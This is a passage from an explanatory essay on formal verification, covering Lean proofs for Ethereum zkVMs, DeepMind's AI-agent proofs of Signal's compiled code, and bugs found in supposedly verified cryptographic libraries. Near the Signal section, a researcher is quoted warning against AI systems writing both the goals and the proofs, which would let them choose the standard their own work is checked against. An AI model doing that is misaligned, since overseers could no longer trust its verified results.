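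a + b = c + 65,536 × carry

Here c is the result, and the carry should be 0 or 1. If the developers forget to require this, a dishonest prover can set the carry to 32,512 and claim that 2 + 2 = 5. The product 65,536 × 32,512 is p − 1, which counts as −1, so the right-hand side is 5 − 1 = 4 and the equation holds. Adding the constraint carry × (carry − 1) = 0 prevents this. Tests with an honest prover would pass with or without this constraint, because an honest prover always sets the carry correctly.

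A Lean proof does reveal the omission. For each instruction, the theorem covers every row of numbers that satisfies the constraints. Soundness means that if such a row's inputs match the machine's state, its outputs must match the official RISC-V specification. Completeness is the reverse property, that an honest prover can always produce a valid row for a valid program.

Succinct announced in October 2025 that it and the security company Nethermind had verified all 62 of SP1's core instructions. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) reports that the Ethereum Foundation checked this in May 2026 and found complete, correct soundness proofs for 51 of them. The other 11 had no theorem, an unfinished proof, a theorem about the wrong thing, or an assumption that excluded some valid programs. Each theorem also covered only one step. Succinct's announcement said it assumed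 that memory returns what the program last stored and that the separate parts of the system communicate correctly.

Later projects have proved more of this. In February, *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension* (Sun, 2026) announced proofs for all 45 instructions of another zkVM, OpenVM, and for the consistency of its memory. The work found no bugs in the constraints. Nethermind's *From CertiPlonk to zkVMs* reports theorems for a third zkVM, Pico, covering 62 instructions in the 64-bit version and 45 in the 32-bit version. That project is still in progress, and the team has checked the tables Pico uses for small operations on bytes only informally. In August, the foundation's staff were still working on a proof for a fourth zkVM, ZisK.

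That month Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore (2026), in *Introducing zkvmBlast*, presented a testing tool that runs the same program on several zkVMs and compares the results. It had found seven bugs across SP1, Pico and OpenVM, three zkVMs that had each undergone at least some formal verification. The bugs don't contradict the proofs, because the theorems concerned soundness, while the bugs concerned completeness or the way a zkVM ran a program before proving anything. Ethereum also needs completeness, because a zkVM that can't prove a valid block could hold up the network.

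### Bugs between correct parts

Buterin values end-to-end proofs because they also cover the connections between parts, and a zkVM has many of these. It divides its work among tables called chips, which exchange results through a shared record called a bus. A chip that computes 2 + 3 = 5 posts the entry (2, 3, 5) with a weight of +1. A chip that needs the sum takes the same entry with a weight of −1. The verifier checks that the weights cancel, so no chip can take (2, 3, 6) unless some chip has posted it.

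In Nethermind's Lean proofs, the proof for each chip must establish any result the chip posts. It may assume any result the chip takes, but must then show that the chip made a proper request. Pico's arithmetic chip checks that the inputs to a multiplication are in range, but for an addition, the chip making the request must do this. A developer could easily assume that the arithmetic chip checks both, in which case the inputs to additions would go unchecked even though each chip looked fine to its own author. In Lean, the arithmetic chip's proof assumes that the inputs to an addition are in range, and the requesting chip's proof must establish it, so the combined proof fails until somebody supplies the missing check.

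OpenVM's memory proof uses the same idea. Each time the program uses a memory address, a chip takes the old entry, with its value and time, and posts a new one with a later time. If all entries except the opening and closing ones cancel, the uses of each address must form a single chain, so the program can't read a value that was never there. The number of entries must also stay below the prime used in OpenVM's arithmetic, because otherwise enough copies of a false entry could add up to zero.

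The zkVM cuts a long computation into segments, proves each one, and then proves that it has verified all those proofs, a technique called recursion. If this last step fails to check that each segment starts where the previous one stopped, an attacker could change a balance between two segments and still have a valid proof for each. In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) warn that developers often leave the connections between components implicit, so a system can be unsafe even if every component is sound. Gunton recommends proving a few theorems about the whole system, because it is hard to work out what many small theorems jointly guarantee.

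### The program on top

The third theorem, about the program that checks blocks, is the least complete. Evm-asm had no proofs for its block-checking code in late November. Developers who instead compile existing Ethereum software have to trust the compiler. The Ethereum Foundation's *zkEVM Security Overview* (2026) rates this a high concern. For example, Rust's developers guarantee that their compiler can build programs for the 32-bit RISC-V target common among zkVMs, but don't necessarily test those programs before a release.

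A grant to the company Runtime Verification addresses this gap by funding work to prove that revm, a widely used EVM written in Rust, still matches a formal description of the EVM after compilation to RISC-V instructions.

The security overview relies more on diversity than on formal verification, which can take a long time and so isn't a condition for using zkEVMs. Ethereum's computers would accept a block only after checking several proofs, made with different zkVMs and different versions of the block-checking program. A forger would then need a usable flaw in each combination. Shared components weaken this protection, so the overview also recommends tracking which cryptographic libraries the systems have in common.

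### StarkWare's proofs

StarkWare, a company that uses STARKs to help blockchains handle more transactions, began using Lean several years ago. Its programs run on a virtual machine called Cairo rather than on RISC-V. Jeremy Avigad, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the consultant Yoav Seginer worked with its engineers on the proofs, which StarkWare (2026) describes as labour-intensive. They proved that any solution to the Stone prover's equations represents a correct run of the Cairo machine, and they found no errors.

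Proofs about other code uncovered a small bug in work on several important functions, including one that checks signatures, and a few more in work on the building blocks of the Cairo compiler. StarkWare fixed them. For the compiler, the team worked on completeness as well as soundness. StarkWare also used Lean while designing its privacy software, and built certain features, such as protection against spending the same money twice, only after proving the design.

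*Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, published in June 2026, covers the AIR, or system of equations, of the company's newer prover, S-two. According to *Isabelle/STARK*, the Lean proof shows that if S-two's equations have a solution, the claim about the computation is true. Nethermind proves the same kind of theorem about RISC-V machines. The separate claim that nobody can get a proof accepted without having a solution depends on the proof system.

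### Deadlines for a stack that keeps changing

By December 2025, zkVMs could prove 99% of Ethereum's blocks in under 10 seconds on the foundation's target hardware, so the foundation turned its attention from speed to security. It had already proposed 128 bits as the long-term target in July, when the Ethereum Foundation (2025) was willing to accept 100 bits in the first months of use. Kadianakis then announced three milestones for 2026:

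| Deadline | Provable security | Largest final proof | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February | No minimum | No limit | Connect all circuits to soundcalc |
| End of May | 100 bits | 600 KiB | Describe how proofs combine and sketch why this is sound |
| End of December | 128 bits | 300 KiB | Give a formal argument that the combination is sound |

Soundcalc is the foundation's tool for estimating a system's security from its settings and the latest mathematical results. In February, Khovratovich and colleagues moved the last deadline to early December to leave time for review before the holidays. They also asked each team to write a paper explaining its whole design, with stages due on 1 May, 1 September and 1 December.

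OpenVM had 100 bits of provable security by 10 February, before the May deadline, but it is unclear from the public evidence whether the other teams met that deadline or whether any team has reached 128 bits. Succinct states in *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet* that its system no longer depends on one disputed group of conjectures. The Ethereum Foundation's *Track Progress*, as updated on 2 November, gives no security levels or proof sizes. It shows that OpenVM, ZisK and a newer zkVM called LambdaVM passed all 72 instruction tests, and that soundcalc was not yet an active requirement.

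Alexander Hicks, who leads the verification project, called its subject a "large, complex, and unstable stack" in a talk (*Verifying zkEVMs*, by Hicks (2026)). For example, the February proof for OpenVM covered a 32-bit machine, but the foundation's tracker now accepts only 64-bit ones, so the proof doesn't automatically apply to the version listed there.

Kadianakis expects formal verification to reach its full potential only once the designs have mostly settled, but the project isn't waiting for that. The Ethereum Foundation says on its website that it won't ask developers to freeze their code, and that it funds methods teams can maintain as the code changes. It sometimes funds different approaches to the same problem to see which works best.

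To maintain a proof, teams first need to know which version of the software it covers. SP1's published proofs didn't identify which version of SP1 they came from, whereas Nethermind's tool for Pico stamps the version and date on everything it extracts. Gunton wants teams to extract the constraints and rebuild the proofs after every relevant change. That would have taken a great deal of labor when people wrote proofs by hand. Reducing that labor with AI may matter more for maintenance than for the original verification, because maintenance continues as long as the software changes.

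### Consensus protocols

Consensus protocols fit Buterin's criterion less well, though one of their properties is simple. Honest computers should never settle on two conflicting blocks. A common design uses 3f + 1 computers, of which at most f are faulty or dishonest, and makes a block final when 2f + 1 have voted for it. Suppose two conflicting blocks both became final. Together they received at least 4f + 2 votes from only 3f + 1 computers, so at least f + 1 computers voted for both. At most f are faulty or dishonest, so at least one honest computer voted for both, which the rules forbid.

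With four computers, for example, f is 1 and each block needs three votes. Two final blocks would need six votes, so at least two of the four computers would have to vote for both, and at most one computer can be dishonest.

The argument is short enough to check by hand, but it leaves out much of what Ethereum needs. It assumes that the same computers voted on both blocks, but Ethereum's validators join and leave, and the counting would fail if the two groups of voters barely overlapped. The property would also hold for a protocol that never finalized a block. Ruling that out requires a proof that the protocol makes progress, which depends on how late messages can arrive and how many computers can be offline. Ethereum also penalizes validators for certain kinds of misconduct, so someone must specify which validators should lose money and prove that honest ones won't.

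Buterin thinks proving consensus software correct is still worth trying, because bugs in it have been common. He mentions ongoing work on protocols and proofs in Lean but doesn't name any property that this work has established.

### Contract languages

Buterin's other example is verification in two smart contract languages, Vyper and Verity. He doesn't name a theorem for either, but such work could prove, for example, that a transfer in an ordinary token contract never changes the total number of tokens. Suppose a contract reads the sender's and recipient's balances, subtracts the payment from the first, adds it to the second, and stores the two results in that order.

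This works unless somebody sends tokens to themselves. If they have 100 tokens and send 40, the contract reads the balance of 100 twice, stores 60 for the sender, then replaces it with 140 for the recipient, which creates 40 new tokens. An attempt to prove that the total stays the same for all senders and recipients would fail on this case. Reading the recipient's balance after storing the sender's fixes the bug. The contract then stores 60, reads it back and adds 40 to get 100.

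The property can be stated in one sentence and would stay the same if the developers added fees, spending limits or other features to the transfer function. It doesn't restrict who can make a transfer, so the contract also needs a theorem that only the owner, or someone the owner has authorised, can move tokens.

A verified compiler would extend both theorems to the code the EVM runs. Every contract written in the language could rely on the same compiler proof, so developers would need to prove only what is specific to their own contract.

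## The test on a deployed system: Signal's encryption code

Buterin made his case for internet software as well as for blockchains. One of his examples is Signal, a messaging app that encrypts each message on the sender's device so that the organisation running the servers can't read it. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol. Buterin used Signal to show how a vague word like "secure" can become a theorem. The theorem is that anyone who can learn a session's key by eavesdropping can also solve the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) problem, which cryptographers believe ordinary computers can't feasibly solve.

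### From "secure" to a theorem

The problem comes from a method that lets two people agree on a secret while others listen. Alice and Bob publicly choose a prime number and a number g. Alice picks a secret number a and sends g^a, keeping only the remainder after division by the prime. Bob picks a secret number b and sends g^b in the same way. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, and both get g^(ab).

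Suppose the prime is 23, g = 4, Alice picks 3 and Bob picks 5. Alice divides 4^3 = 64 by 23 and sends the remainder, 18. Bob does the same with 4^5 = 1,024 and sends 12. Alice then computes 12^3, Bob computes 18^5, and both get a remainder of 3, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper who sees 18 and 12 can find the secret by trying every exponent, because there are only 11 different powers of 4 here. Signal uses points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders, which gives about 2^252 possibilities.

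In the DDH problem, a solver receives g^a, g^b and a third number, and has to tell whether the third number is g^(ab) or a random power of g. In the small example, the third number is the real secret in (18, 12, 3) but not in (18, 12, 8).

The theorem's proof is a reduction, an argument that turns any successful attack on one thing into a solution to something else. Suppose somebody has an eavesdropping program, E. It hears what Alice and Bob send, receives a number, and can tell whether that number is their secret or a random one. Its owner can then solve a DDH puzzle (X, Y, Z) in three steps:

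1. Give X to E as Alice's message and Y as Bob's.
2. Give Z to E as the possible secret.
3. If E answers "real", conclude that Z is g^(ab). Otherwise conclude that it is random.

E's inputs are exactly what they would be in a real session, so the answer to the puzzle is right as often as E is. If nobody can solve DDH, then nobody can have a program like E. Signal's handshake performs several of these exchanges and hashes the results together, so a full reduction takes more steps but works on the same principle.

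The theorem is stronger because an attack only requires E to tell the real secret from a random one. Suppose E could work out just the first binary digit of the secret. It could answer "real" whenever that digit matched, which would always happen with the real secret and about half the time with a random one. E would then do better than guessing, so even this small leak would give an advantage at solving DDH.

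The solver also has to be about as fast as the eavesdropper. Proving only that some solver exists would be worthless, because a program can always find the answer eventually by trying every exponent.

### What passive secrecy leaves out

Cryptographers call this property passive secrecy, because the attacker only listens. An attacker who can change messages doesn't need to solve DDH, and the theorem remains true because it doesn't cover such attackers. In the example above, Mallory could intercept both numbers, pick the secret 2, and send 4^2 = 16 to both Alice and Bob. Alice would compute 16^3 and get 2, while Bob would compute 16^5 and get 6. Mallory can compute both results, so Mallory can read each message and re-encrypt it with the other key before passing it on.

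Symbolic Software (2026), which makes a protocol-checking tool called Verifpal, ran a version of this attack on a model of Signal. Verifpal looks for attacks by replacing values in the protocol with ones the attacker knows. Its search of the Signal model had never finished, because the number of combinations grew too fast. After fixing this, the company let the attacker replace both people's long-term identity keys, and three messages lost both confidentiality and authentication. No protocol can protect people who start with the wrong keys, so this isn't a flaw in Signal. Signal lets users compare a "safety number" in person to check that they have the right keys.

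Passive secrecy also does not cover attackers who steal keys from a phone, or programming mistakes. The theorem could hold for the protocol as specified even if a bug made the app send its keys to anyone who requested them.

### Signal Shot

Signal Shot is a public project that uses Lean to verify both Signal's protocol and the Rust code that implements it. Three organisations run it, according to Lean FRO (2026): Lean FRO itself, which develops Lean; Signal, represented by Rolfe Schmidt; and the Beneficial AI Foundation, represented by the physicist Max Tegmark.

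The first stage covers the protocol's design, and slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation describe abstract models of the protocol and its attackers and the security properties to prove. The plan for the code is to translate it from Rust into Lean with a tool called Aeneas and have AI help prove the translation correct. In slides written before the launch, Lean's creator, de Moura, argued that the readiness of the tools had replaced AI's abilities as the obstacle.

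The foundation also pays for outside work. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* mentions that the company plans to take part and has already used Aeneas to verify Rust libraries for zkVMs.

### AlphaProof Code

Google DeepMind took a different route. On 10 November 2026, it announced that AI agents had proved the core protections of Signal's code "down to machine instructions" (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*). Kohli and Chaudhuri both sit on the steering committee of CSLib, a Lean computer science library that Signal Shot uses.

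The technical account is by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*. AlphaProof Code is a system of many agents, which the team applied to libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. People and agents divided the work roughly as follows:

1. The team chose what to verify and wrote instructions for agents with different jobs, such as writing specifications, proving theorems and coordinating the others.
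2. Agents wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, its registers and memory, and the way a Linux program runs.
3. People and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into Lean. Human experts reviewed every specification.
4. Agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon wrote the proofs, in the usual loop with Lean's kernel. The system accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification.
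5. Agents audited the result and marked about 1% of it for people to look at again.

This took four weeks. DeepMind's researchers said such work has historically taken expert teams years, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). But they had a head start because Signal had already verified parts of its code, as Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* notes, citing WIRED.

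The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean. A reader of Bruce Schneier's blog noted that a paperback has about 10,000 lines and asked who would read it all. Nobody has to read 650 paperbacks of proof, because the kernel has checked them. But the proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people do have to trust. Those lines would fill about two and a half paperbacks and are much harder to read than a novel.

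### Why DeepMind verified the compiled program

The team verified a binary for AArch64, the 64-bit version of the Arm processors found in most phones, rather than starting from libsignal's source code. A binary is the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces, so the proofs don't depend on Rust's compiler or on a translation from Rust into Lean. If the compiler had introduced a mistake that broke one of the proved properties, the proof would have failed. The same method should work for programs written in other languages, since they all end up as machine instructions.

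Hirai wanted this advantage from writing an EVM in assembly, but DeepMind got it without having anyone write assembly. That matters for the dispute over evm-asm, whose critics objected to throwing away years of work on Ethereum's existing Rust software. If agents can verify an ordinary compiler's output, developers could keep that software and prove properties of the compiled version. They would need different processor definitions, because zkVMs use RISC-V, and they would have to repair the proof whenever a change to the software or the compiler produced a new binary.

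Working at this level also takes a lot more proof. About 1.2 million lines concern the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million connect it to the machine instructions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Most earlier work on cryptographic protocols stopped at the design and left out this second part, which makes up more than 80% of the proof.

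As in evm-asm, the processor definitions could contain mistakes. But they are not specific to Signal, so other projects can reuse them, and each new user has a reason to check them.

Chaudhuri and colleagues call their proofs the first to connect protocol-level security with the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Nasrabadi (2025) had already presented CryptoBap, a framework for verifying the security of protocols directly on their machine code, for both Arm and RISC-V processors. DeepMind's contribution was to connect protocol security to code that a very large number of people already rely on, without changing that code to make the proof easier.

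### What the proofs cover

The proofs concern two parts of the protocol. One is PQXDH, the handshake that starts a conversation. The recipient may be offline, so their phone leaves some public keys on Signal's server in advance. The sender's phone uses them to combine several Diffie–Hellman secrets with another secret that should withstand attack by a quantum computer.

The Triple Ratchet then uses a one-way function to derive a new key for every message, and the phones delete the old keys. From time to time it also mixes in fresh secrets, some from Diffie–Hellman exchanges and some from a quantum-resistant method.

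The team proved four main properties:

- handshake secrecy, meaning that an attacker can't learn the secret the handshake produces;
- authentication, meaning that a message that appears to come from Alice really does;
- forward secrecy, meaning that stealing today's keys doesn't expose earlier messages;
- post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation can become private again after a theft.

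Suppose a thief copies every key on Alice's phone just after message 10 and then loses access to the phone. Messages 1 to 10 stay secret because the thief can't run the one-way function backwards, but messages 11 and 12 may be exposed because the thief can run it forwards. Once the two phones have mixed in a fresh secret that the thief doesn't have, later messages are safe again. A ratchet can't stop a thief who keeps access to the phone from reading everything.

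The strength of the guarantee depends on the type of proof. A computational proof treats the attacker as an arbitrary program and puts an upper limit on its chance of success, as the DDH reduction does. A symbolic proof assumes that encrypted messages can be read only with the right key, and checks whether any sequence of allowed steps gives the attacker that key. Symbolic proofs are good at finding mistakes in the order of messages or the handling of keys, but they can't detect an encryption method that leaks a little information each time it is used.

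According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover message confidentiality, authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. A separate symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against someone who gets a quantum computer in the future. The evidence is therefore more idealised and covers less for the threat that led Signal to redesign its protocol. Libnanews notes that PQXDH's authentication still relies on a problem that a quantum computer could solve. Someone who had such a computer during the handshake might be able to impersonate one of the two people.

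### The cryptography underneath

These proofs assume that the basic cryptographic functions are implemented correctly. Libnanews reports that the team represented them by contracts. A contract states what a function does, and the rest of the proof uses that statement instead of the function's code. If the code for multiplying points on the elliptic curve gave a wrong answer for one rare input, the theorems would not reveal it. The computational proofs also assume that the functions, when correctly implemented, are hard to break.

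Other researchers have used AI on this lower layer. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system called CryptoProver. Its makers applied it to curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library that Signal uses, without changing the library's executable code. They had to supply the contracts for its main functions and a trusted collection of arithmetic facts. Verification then took hours.

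The two results don't quite fit together because CryptoProver uses Verus, a tool that checks Rust source code, while DeepMind's guarantee applies to the compiled code. To combine them, somebody would have to prove the same facts about the compiled functions or trust the compiler to preserve them. In CryptoProver's other test, on an encryption library called chacha20, the proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions written for particular processors.

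DeepMind also excluded key generation, which is a worrying gap. The makers of Debian, a version of Linux, once changed the OpenSSL library in a way that made it produce keys attackers could guess. If something similar happened to Signal, an attacker could guess its keys even though the theorems, which assume the phones have chosen good keys, would still be true.

### Putting two old bugs back

A successful proof could mean that the code is secure, or that the theorem is so weak that insecure code would satisfy it too. To find out which, the team put two real bugs that Signal's developers had fixed long ago back into test versions of the program, one at a time. In both cases, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the flawed version violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

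*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a WIRED passage that describes this as showing that the old versions could not be verified. The result was stronger than that, because it was a proof that they were insecure. When an agent fails to find a proof of security, the code could be wrong or the agent might not be good enough. A proof of insecurity shows that the code is wrong. It also shows that the specification constrains the code, since no program can violate a theorem that is true whatever the code does.

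The test was small, though. The team knew about both bugs beforehand, so the test doesn't show how the system would handle a flaw nobody had thought of. Both bugs violated symbolic theorems, which leaves open whether the computational ones are equally sensitive. The test would be more convincing if outsiders planted bugs of their own choosing and didn't tell the team where. They could do much of this themselves, because DeepMind has published its specifications and proofs.

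The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the current code. This is consistent with AI searches of other heavily audited software, such as curl. It also means the project has not yet shown verification stopping an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

### What the result doesn't cover

The team verified a small command-line program, linked to libsignal, that starts a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. The proof doesn't cover everything in libsignal, and it leaves out group chats and the phone app. Some early coverage made the result sound broader than it is. Tom's Hardware, for example, called it a complete formal proof of the code behind Signal's encryption.

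The proof also covers only one binary, built for Linux on an Arm processor. An iPhone runs a different build, and an Android phone might too. WhatsApp and Google Messages benefit from the part of the proof about the protocol, but the part about machine instructions applies to them only if they run the same instructions.

Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, argues that the proof doesn't show Signal has no bugs, because it doesn't rule out crashes or memory leaks. Ganglani is a software blogger rather than a cryptographer, but the argument is sound for crashes. A program that stops working reveals no messages, so it can satisfy every secrecy theorem. A secrecy proof would not have caught the gossipsub bug that could knock Ethereum's validators offline.

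The most serious omission is probably the app itself. A secure core of the kind Buterin recommends can protect less in a messaging app than in a wallet, because the app has to show people their messages. Once libsignal has decrypted a message, the app, the keyboard and the operating system may all be able to read it. If someone added code to the app that copied messages after decryption, DeepMind's proof would still hold. Encryption still protects messages from anyone who can reach only the network or the servers, so another reader of Schneier's blog went too far in writing that encryption without a secure device is worse than nothing.

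DeepMind hasn't disclosed what the work cost. It did the project for free as research and hasn't announced plans to sell verification as a service, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which summarises an Ars Technica report. The work took only four weeks, but without knowing how many agents ran, nobody outside the company can work out whether a smaller organisation could afford it.

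### How Signal and others responded

Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said that earlier verification had focused on smaller pieces of the code, and that DeepMind's approach allowed verification to expand significantly. Kret also said it gave Signal "even greater confidence in our code's privacy guarantees", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*. Signal has an interest in praising a favourable review, but it is also well placed to know which parts of its code nobody had verified before.

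Schneier, a cryptographer, wrote only that it "seems like a good thing" and raised no technical objection. He wrote this a week after the announcement, too soon for anyone to have properly examined the 26,000 lines of specifications. Any serious criticism will most likely be about those specifications.

DeepMind researcher Chaudhuri told WIRED that he and his colleagues had "a long distance to go" before they could do this for all the world's software. He also said he didn't want AI systems to write both the goals and the proofs, which would let them choose the standard their own work is checked against.

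### The prediction after six months

DeepMind's result came just under six months after Buterin published his essay on 18 May. It strongly supports the claim that AI can write the proofs. The proof is more than 30 times as long as the original one for seL4. Line counts are a poor measure, because AI-written proofs can be long-winded and the two projects proved different things. But when Hirai joined Ethereum, it would have seemed implausible to prove something about the compiled code of a major messaging protocol in four weeks. The result also goes well beyond the small exercises and benchmark projects that provided most of the earlier evidence about AI and software proofs.

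The evidence gives less support to the claim that people would then have little left to read. The DDH theorem can be stated in one sentence, but the theorems about Signal's compiled code depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Chaudhuri and colleagues spent most of their effort on specifications, and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They also found that writing specifications against real code was a stress test for the published research on the protocol. Buterin and Kleppmann had both expected specifications to become the difficult part. The Signal work adds evidence of how much effort specifications still take, even for a protocol that cryptographers have studied for years. Most software has no comparable published designs to start from.

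It is also too early to conclude that ordinary developers can do this. DeepMind had its own models, in-house experts and an unknown amount of computing power. Buterin wanted verification to make people less dependent on a few powerful companies, but in this case one of those companies did the verifying. Even so, anyone can run the published proof through Lean's kernel without trusting Google. They would still have to check that the specifications are right and that the program on their phone contains the code DeepMind verified.

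## Bugs in verified software: unproved parts and wrong specifications

People have found serious bugs in software that its makers described as formally verified. Some were in code that the proofs did not cover. *Verification Theatre* (Nadim Kobeissi, 2026) uses the term "verification boundary" for the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them. Every verified system has such a boundary. Other bugs were in the theorem being proved, which can misstate what the program should do or leave out something important.

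AI should help much more with unproved code than with theorems that specify the wrong behavior. If AI agents make proofs easier to produce, developers can prove more of their code, but easier proofs won't correct a wrong theorem.

### The proof that contained the attack

Buterin's oldest example is a proof written by hand. In 1979 Michael Rabin proposed an encryption scheme in which the public key is a number n, the product of two large secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. Decrypting the message requires finding a square root modulo n, which is easy for someone who knows the primes.

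Rabin's scheme came with a proof that anyone who can read messages without being given the primes can also find the primes. Like the theorem about Signal's key exchange, it is a reduction. Suppose someone has a program that finds square roots, and n is 77. They pick a number, say 10, square it, and divide by 77, which leaves a remainder of 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. The program is given only the 23, so its answer can't depend on which of the four the person picked. If it returns 45, they subtract 10 and get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and that reveals both primes. An answer of 32 also works. If the answer is 10 or 67, they learn nothing and can try again with another number.

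Nobody knows a feasible way to find the primes when n is large, so it seemed that nobody could have such a program. But Alice can find square roots because she owns the private key. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who tricks her into decrypting a few chosen numbers, and sees the results, can work out her key by following the steps of Rabin's proof. The theorem was true, but it covered only attackers who had no access to decrypted messages.

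Buterin took this case from a 2004 critique of security proofs by Alfred Menezes and Neal Koblitz. They describe other designs that a change made easier to prove secure but less natural, and that then failed in ways their designers hadn't considered. A theorem about secrecy can also leave out physical attacks, such as reading a key from a chip's power use.

### Where CompCert's proof stopped

CompCert, the verified C compiler that Hirai considered for Ethereum, shows that machine-checked proofs have the same limits. In 2011 researchers reported that it had produced an instruction for PowerPC processors containing the number −44,432. The instruction has room for only 16 binary digits, so it can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert's definition of the processor left out this limit because its developers assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would catch numbers that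 were too large. CompCert could therefore produce an invalid instruction without contradicting its proof.

A 2022 paper described a simpler bug, in a version of CompCert for the KVX processor. When the compiler chose the instruction `nand`, it printed `and`, which gives the opposite result in every binary digit, so the answer was always wrong. The bug was easy to miss because the compiler used `nand` only for one rare pattern. Researchers found it by compiling randomly generated programs.

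Both bugs were at the point where CompCert passes its output to another program. Evm-asm has a similar unproved step, the printing of its instructions, which zkSecurity only tests. DeepMind avoided this problem for Signal by verifying the finished binary.

### Nine bugs in unverified code

Kobeissi studied two newer libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, from the company Cryspen. Cryspen has since moved its cryptographic engineering to a spin-off, CE Labs (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026), and some of Kobeissi's posts now use that name even for events before the split.

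Libcrux combines code from an older verified project called HACL* with newer Rust code. To verify the newer code, Cryspen uses a tool called hax to translate it into the language of the proof assistant F*. Hpke-rs implements HPKE, a standard way of encrypting messages to somebody's public key. Signal uses both libraries.

The study describes thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Nine of the thirteen are in unverified code. One of these nine had caused real decryption failures in Signal's quantum-resistant ratchet because different versions of the same code used different byte orders.

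Another bug had come to light in November 2025, when Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys from the same secret seed on two computers, one from Apple and one with a different Arm processor. Some Arm processors have a special instruction for the SHA-3 hash function. For those without it, libcrux had an unverified substitute that passed the wrong arguments and so computed the wrong hashes, according to *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, from Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software.

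The most dangerous bug was probably in hpke-rs. Its encryption methods need a nonce, a number that must be different for every message encrypted with the same key. They turn the key and nonce into a stream of random-looking binary digits, then flip the message's digits wherever the stream has a 1. For example, the stream 1011 encrypts the message 0110 as 1101. If a later message, 0011, is encrypted with the same key and nonce, it becomes 1000. An eavesdropper who guesses the first message can compare it with 1101 to recover the stream, then decrypt the second.

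Hpke-rs took its nonces from a 32-bit counter. The code checked whether the counter had reached its limit, but the limit was too large for 32 bits to hold. In production builds, the counter would therefore have gone back to zero after 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) operations and started repeating nonces.

RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates this bug critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Only applications that encrypt or decrypt enough messages in one session to make the counter start again are at risk, which would take about 50 days at 1,000 messages a second. Version 0.6.0 uses a 64-bit counter and returns an error when the counter runs out.

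The counter bug seems to be the kind that formal verification is designed to catch, although Symbolic Software argued that bugs like this aren't. The company's own later study of hax confirms that the tool requires a proof that each ordinary addition can't overflow. If the counter had been inside the verification boundary and someone had run the check, the proof would have failed there.

Two more of the nine were in libcrux's code for checking ML-DSA signatures, a quantum-resistant standard. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, a verifier must reject a signature if any number in one part of it is 130,994 or more, ignoring minus signs. The format can't hold anything above 131,072. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports that libcrux doubled a term by mistake and used 262,066 as the bound, so the check could never reject anything. Tests with honest signatures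 would still pass, because honest signers never produce signatures that the check should reject. But a dishonest signer could make one that libcrux accepted and other software rejected, which could split a network whose computers have to agree on which messages are valid.

Sometimes the verified code worked, but the unverified code around it mishandled the result. One verified decryption function in libcrux correctly returned an error when someone had tampered with a message. The unverified code that called it was written as if decryption could not fail, so it crashed. The next line contained the correct error handling, but it was commented out.

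Hpke-rs also lacked a required check against keys that force the shared secret to be zero and so let an attacker predict it. RustSec's *Missing Check for All-Zero X25519 Shared Secret* (2026) explains that this affected only applications that used hpke-rs with another project's key-exchange code instead of libcrux.

### Four errors in specifications and proofs

The other four vulnerabilities are errors in what Cryspen was proving. One concerns ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on a key, which compresses numbers and later expands them. To expand a compressed number x with four binary digits, the program calculates 3,329 × x / 16 and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually round by adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the fraction. The specification should therefore have added 8, but it added 1,664, which is half of 3,329, rounded down. That is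 correct for compressing a number but not for expanding one.

| Compressed number | Correct result | Specification's result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 104 |
| 1 | 208 | 312 |

The Rust program used the correct formula, so any real attempt to prove that it matched this specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. But Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports that Cryspen's build system accepted the proof without checking it, while a status file listed the module as fully verified. The error had been there since August 2024.

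A second error was in a proof about unpacking 12-digit binary numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095. According to one lemma, every result fits in a single binary digit, 0 or 1. The author had apparently copied the lemma from the one-digit version. F* would have rejected it, but the build system skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no script that turned them on.

The third error was a missing step in the specification for ML-KEM encryption, and the fourth was in the definition of a multiplication function, which took two numbers, x and y, and returned x times x. Other statements in the same file, which F* accepted as axioms, described multiplication correctly, so they contradicted the definition. With x = 2 and y = 0, the definition gives 4 and the axioms give 0, and one can prove anything from 4 = 0.

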